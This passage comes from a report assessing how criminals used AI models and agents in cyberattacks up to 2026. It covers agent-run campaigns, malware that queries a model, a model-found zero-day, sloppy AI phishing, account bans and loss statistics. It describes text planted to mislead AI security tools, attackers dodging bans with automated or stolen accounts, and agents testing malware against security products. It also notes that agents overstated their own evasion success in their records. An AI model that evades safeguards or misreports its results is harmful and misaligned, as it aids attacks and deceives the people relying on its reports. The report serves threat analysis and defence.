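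Anthropic first wrote that the model made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake didn't help its credibility, but it hardly affects the main finding. Critics mostly questioned how novel the campaign was and how much the agent had done, rather than whether the campaign took place. In later tests, agents completed long attacks with little or no human help, which makes Anthropic's description easier to believe than it was at the time.

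### Malware that consults a model

In a November 2025 report, Google announced another first, malware that uses a language model while running. The report listed five malicious programs with new AI features. Two were only experiments, and according to Sophos, one of these, the ransomware PromptLock, was most likely an academic project. Google had seen the other three in real operations, but one of them didn't query a model, and its only AI feature was text meant to mislead AI-based security tools.

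Of the remaining two, one searched infected computers for passwords and similar secrets, using AI tools that the victim had already installed. APT28, a group that works for the Russian government, used the other to steal documents in Ukraine. That program got its instructions by prompting an open-weight model, rather than carrying them with it as ordinary malware does.

Malware that works this way can be harder to recognize from its code, but it has to contact an AI service, and defenders can watch for that traffic. Ordinary malware has long been able to collect documents, so the model probably added little to what APT28 could do.

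### A flaw that nobody else knew about

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a plan by several prominent criminals to attack many organizations at once through a flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The tool's makers didn't know about the flaw, so no patch existed. Google believed the criminals had used a language model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. This was the first such case it had seen. Google alerted the makers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

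The evidence for AI came from the exploit itself, which was laid out like a textbook example, with many explanatory notes and an invented severity score that looked official. Google had high confidence in its conclusion, though it did not think the criminals had used Gemini. Style is weaker evidence than a record of requests to a model, since a person can also write tidy code, but few criminals would invent a severity score for their own use.

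The kind of flaw also fits, because it lay in the tool's logic, where a programmer had made an exception to a security check that should have had none. The Codex researchers expected in 2021 that capable models would excel at finding flaws of this sort, and a criminal case bore them out about five years later.

The flaw only let an attacker skip the second proof of identity. The attacker still needed a working username and password, which somebody would have had to steal first, perhaps by phishing.

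### Attacks that run with little supervision

Google had not seen criminals use agents in real attacks as of February 2026, but by September it had. A criminal broke into an organization's cloud computing account and used it to have a group of agents plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems as they came up. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that they obtained thousands of login details belonging to other organizations. The title quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, who also said that attackers' operations had benefited. He called the claim about all attackers an assumption, and nobody has counted how many use AI.

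In the same month, Anthropic published its own collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers activity by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware companies and others that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report measures uplift by how much speed, scale and depth an attacker gains. Anthropic concluded that help along the whole attack chain is the greater danger, and that commentators pay too much attention to models that write exploits.

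Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. This may be why the report has 37 pages on cyber operations and only four on scams and fraud, including a case about a network of fake dating apps. Fraud that uses a model to write ordinary messages is seldom novel, even when it makes a lot of money. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the report provides little evidence of what criminals could do with them.

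On 16 November, Google reported an attack that it said was fully automated. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update had repaired, and attacked through that flaw without waiting for a person. Data recovered from one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google identified the attackers as Russian speakers from comments in their code, but did not name a group or a state.

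It isn't entirely clear what "fully automated" means here. Otto reports that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026), in the Hill article *Google*, reports that Google placed the threat at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both can be true if someone set the system up and then left it to run. One of the system's files contained instructions for a human user. Google's claim that this was the first such attack is also hard to check, because Blackpoint Cyber had mentioned a purported ransomware attack by an agent in July.

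The attacks used no groundbreaking methods, as Hultquist told reporters. They exploited flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, so an organization that installed the updates quickly enough was safe from them. They also left plenty of traces for investigators. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had likewise been much better at breaking in than at staying hidden.

### Careless attackers

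*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a November 2026 talk in Dublin by Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, who thinks much of the alarm about AI is "marketing nonsense". One criminal group used to send careful imitations of messages from US government agencies. Since it started using AI, its emails have often failed to match their own subject lines or attachments, and some have been blank. Its fake websites now look alike, which makes them easier to recognize. Proofpoint also often finds malware that doesn't work, or that does something quite different from what the comments in its code describe.

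Larson suspects that correct grammar can work against an attacker, because real colleagues make mistakes. Proofpoint's review of the year, *2026* (4 December 2026), similarly describes AI-assisted email crime as much sloppier than the warnings suggested.

Google's figures include some similarly sloppy work. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two serious flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work and AI had probably written them.

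The AI-written emails that specialists can recognize may not be typical. Suppose half of all AI-assisted phishing emails are careless and half are careful, and a company recognizes AI's role in 80% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Then 94% of the AI-assisted emails it knows about will be careless. Larson's examples show that AI has made some attackers worse, or at least lazier, but not that it has had this effect on most of them.

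Careless campaigns can still be profitable if they cost little to run, and AI website builders can reduce that cost. TahawulTech's *Cybercriminals abuse AI website creation app for phishing* reports that in 2025 Proofpoint thought these services, which build sites in minutes, were making crime easier, but that emails and scripts written by language models had had little impact.

Sophos also found that attackers' speed had changed more than their methods. Its most detailed case began in May 2026, when it discovered an attacker's device inside a customer's network. About a dozen agents were writing malware there and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. They produced nearly 80 modules and did in days what would have taken a person weeks. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware. The agents reported almost complete success in evading detection in their records,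 but Sophos found that the evidence didn't fully support this.

Sophos learned all this only because the attacker had left their whole development setup on a device that it could examine. The finished malware contained no AI, so a victim who found only the malware could not have known how it was made. Sophos concludes that AI's part in an attack is often invisible, and that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

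In other cases, AI played only a small part. During one ransom negotiation, the attackers sent their victim a detailed analysis of the stolen files and the legal trouble the files might cause. Sophos strongly suspected that a model had written the analysis. In 2023, OpenAI had listed summarizing stolen data as a possible misuse of GPT-4.

A fraud that Sophos investigated in the UK shows how much of the work people still do. Over several months, a victim took "lessons" in a messaging group about an investment platform supposedly run by AI, and lost hundreds of thousands of pounds. AI was the selling point, but a different person seems to have operated each of the friendly characters in the group, following a script. A language model could have played those characters, but the fraudsters would still have needed a person to collect cash. When the victim mentioned having almost £20,000 at home,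 they sent a courier for it within 24 hours.

### What each company can see

All these companies have a commercial interest in being believed, though they don't all benefit from the same message. Google announced its November findings together with a product that uses AI to defend against AI. Proofpoint's marketing contradicts its researcher, Larson: a sales brief says that AI amplifies attackers' methods and helps them reach victims worldwide. The week Larson's talk made the news, TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* reported a Proofpoint survey under a headline about criminals operating at an unprecedented scale. Larson's view deserves some extra weight because a more alarming one would sell more software.

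| Company | What it sells | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its models | Requests to Claude and Claude's replies | Other models; much of what happens to the victim afterwards |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Models, security products and investigations | Requests to Gemini; break-ins that its investigators examine | Private use of other models, unless it leaves traces |
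| Microsoft | Software, AI services and security products | Activity on its own services and its customers' systems | Private use of models elsewhere |
| Sophos | Security software and services | Systems of more than 625,000 customers; criminal forums | How an attacker made the tools it finds |
| Proofpoint | Email security | Emails sent to its customers | AI's part in a well-made email; most phone calls |

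Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence, because their developers can't see how people use them. APT28 used one through an outside service. According to ITPro, a Chinese group that attacked American medical facilities ran its own model on computers it had broken into. Investigators found this out by examining those computers, and might never have known if the group had used its own hardware.

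### What account bans achieved

Developers usually respond to misuse by disabling the accounts involved, which stops the attacker's activity on that service, at least for a while. Anthropic and Google also used what they learned to improve their safeguards, and Anthropic warned the authorities and other companies.

Monitoring how an attacker uses a language model can be more useful than banning the attacker. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a program and pasted in the address of the server that controlled its malware and the key that protected its messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this mistake to disrupt the group's wider campaign, which a ban alone would not have done.

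But banned attackers come back. In May 2026, Google described criminals who register new accounts automatically, exploit free trials and discard each account once it is used up. Others steal accounts from honest customers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that average prices for stolen access to AI services more than doubled in 2026. Google emphasizes rising demand, but bans may also have contributed by making access scarcer.

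Either way, the price shows that attackers value the leading commercial models enough to pay for them when open-weight models are free to download. Bans hinder attackers for as long as they prefer the commercial models. As open-weight models catch up, attackers will have less reason to use accounts that a provider can monitor and close. No company has published figures showing whether bans reduced total misuse.

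### Has the harm risen?

*AI powered phishing 2026*, a blog post by AutoSPF, a company that sells email protection, cites FBI figures as showing that reported phishing losses rose from $70 million to $215.8 million in 2025. The post links this rise to AI, but it also describes the trial with GPT-4 as a win over human writers and leaves out the experts whose emails did much better than the model's.

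Earlier years make the rise harder to interpret. The FBI put losses from phishing and spoofing at about $160 million in 2022 and only $19 million in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. ChatGPT is not a plausible cause of that drop, and when losses vary this much from year to year, a tripling is weak evidence that language models raised them. Measured from 2022 instead of 2024, the increase is 35%.

The category also leaves out most tailored fraud. If an accounts clerk pays a false invoice because of an email from a supposed manager, the FBI counts the loss as business email compromise. Those losses were $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. They did not clearly increase in the two years after fluent, cheap text became available to everyone. However, these figures predate the agents of 2026, and people report only some of their losses.

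Investigators' figures don't suggest a boom in phishing emails either. Mandiant, Google's investigation business, found in a 2026 report cited by Sophos that attackers got in through email phishing in 6% of intrusions and through voice phishing in 11%. These are shares, so email phishing could have grown while other methods grew faster. Mandiant nevertheless described attackers shifting from generic phishing to personal, rapport-building deception with the help of language models.

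The strongest sign of a change is a rise in the number of software flaws that attackers exploited before the software's makers knew about them. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier that year and an average of eight a month in 2025. If such flaws turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, 22 or more would occur by chance in about one month in 440. One campaign can use several flaws at once, though, so such a month is more likely than that figure suggests. The count also doesn't measure damage, and it would rise if defenders noticed more attacks, which they now have AI to help them do.

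The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found it difficult to show that AI had increased the number or severity of attacks. It is still difficult to show that AI has increased total losses. Sophos's experience suggests that researchers often can't even tell which attacks used AI.

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, and that it would do so mainly by improving existing methods. The forecast about methods has held up well. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) found that attackers' objectives hadn't changed but that their tempo and scale had increased. The forecast about volume and impact may well be right, but the loss figures can't confirm it.

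In May 2025, the NCSC expected that by 2027 AI would further shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation, which had already fallen to days. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to repair the most dangerous flaws, and cited AI as one reason. That month, attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of it.

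The NCSC also thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved. In April 2026, Microsoft still found that a human was typically directing attacks that used AI. Google's November report came about six weeks before 2027. The attack it described was automated, but it was also noisy and relied on flaws that already had patches, so whether it proves the forecast wrong depends on whether it counts as "advanced".
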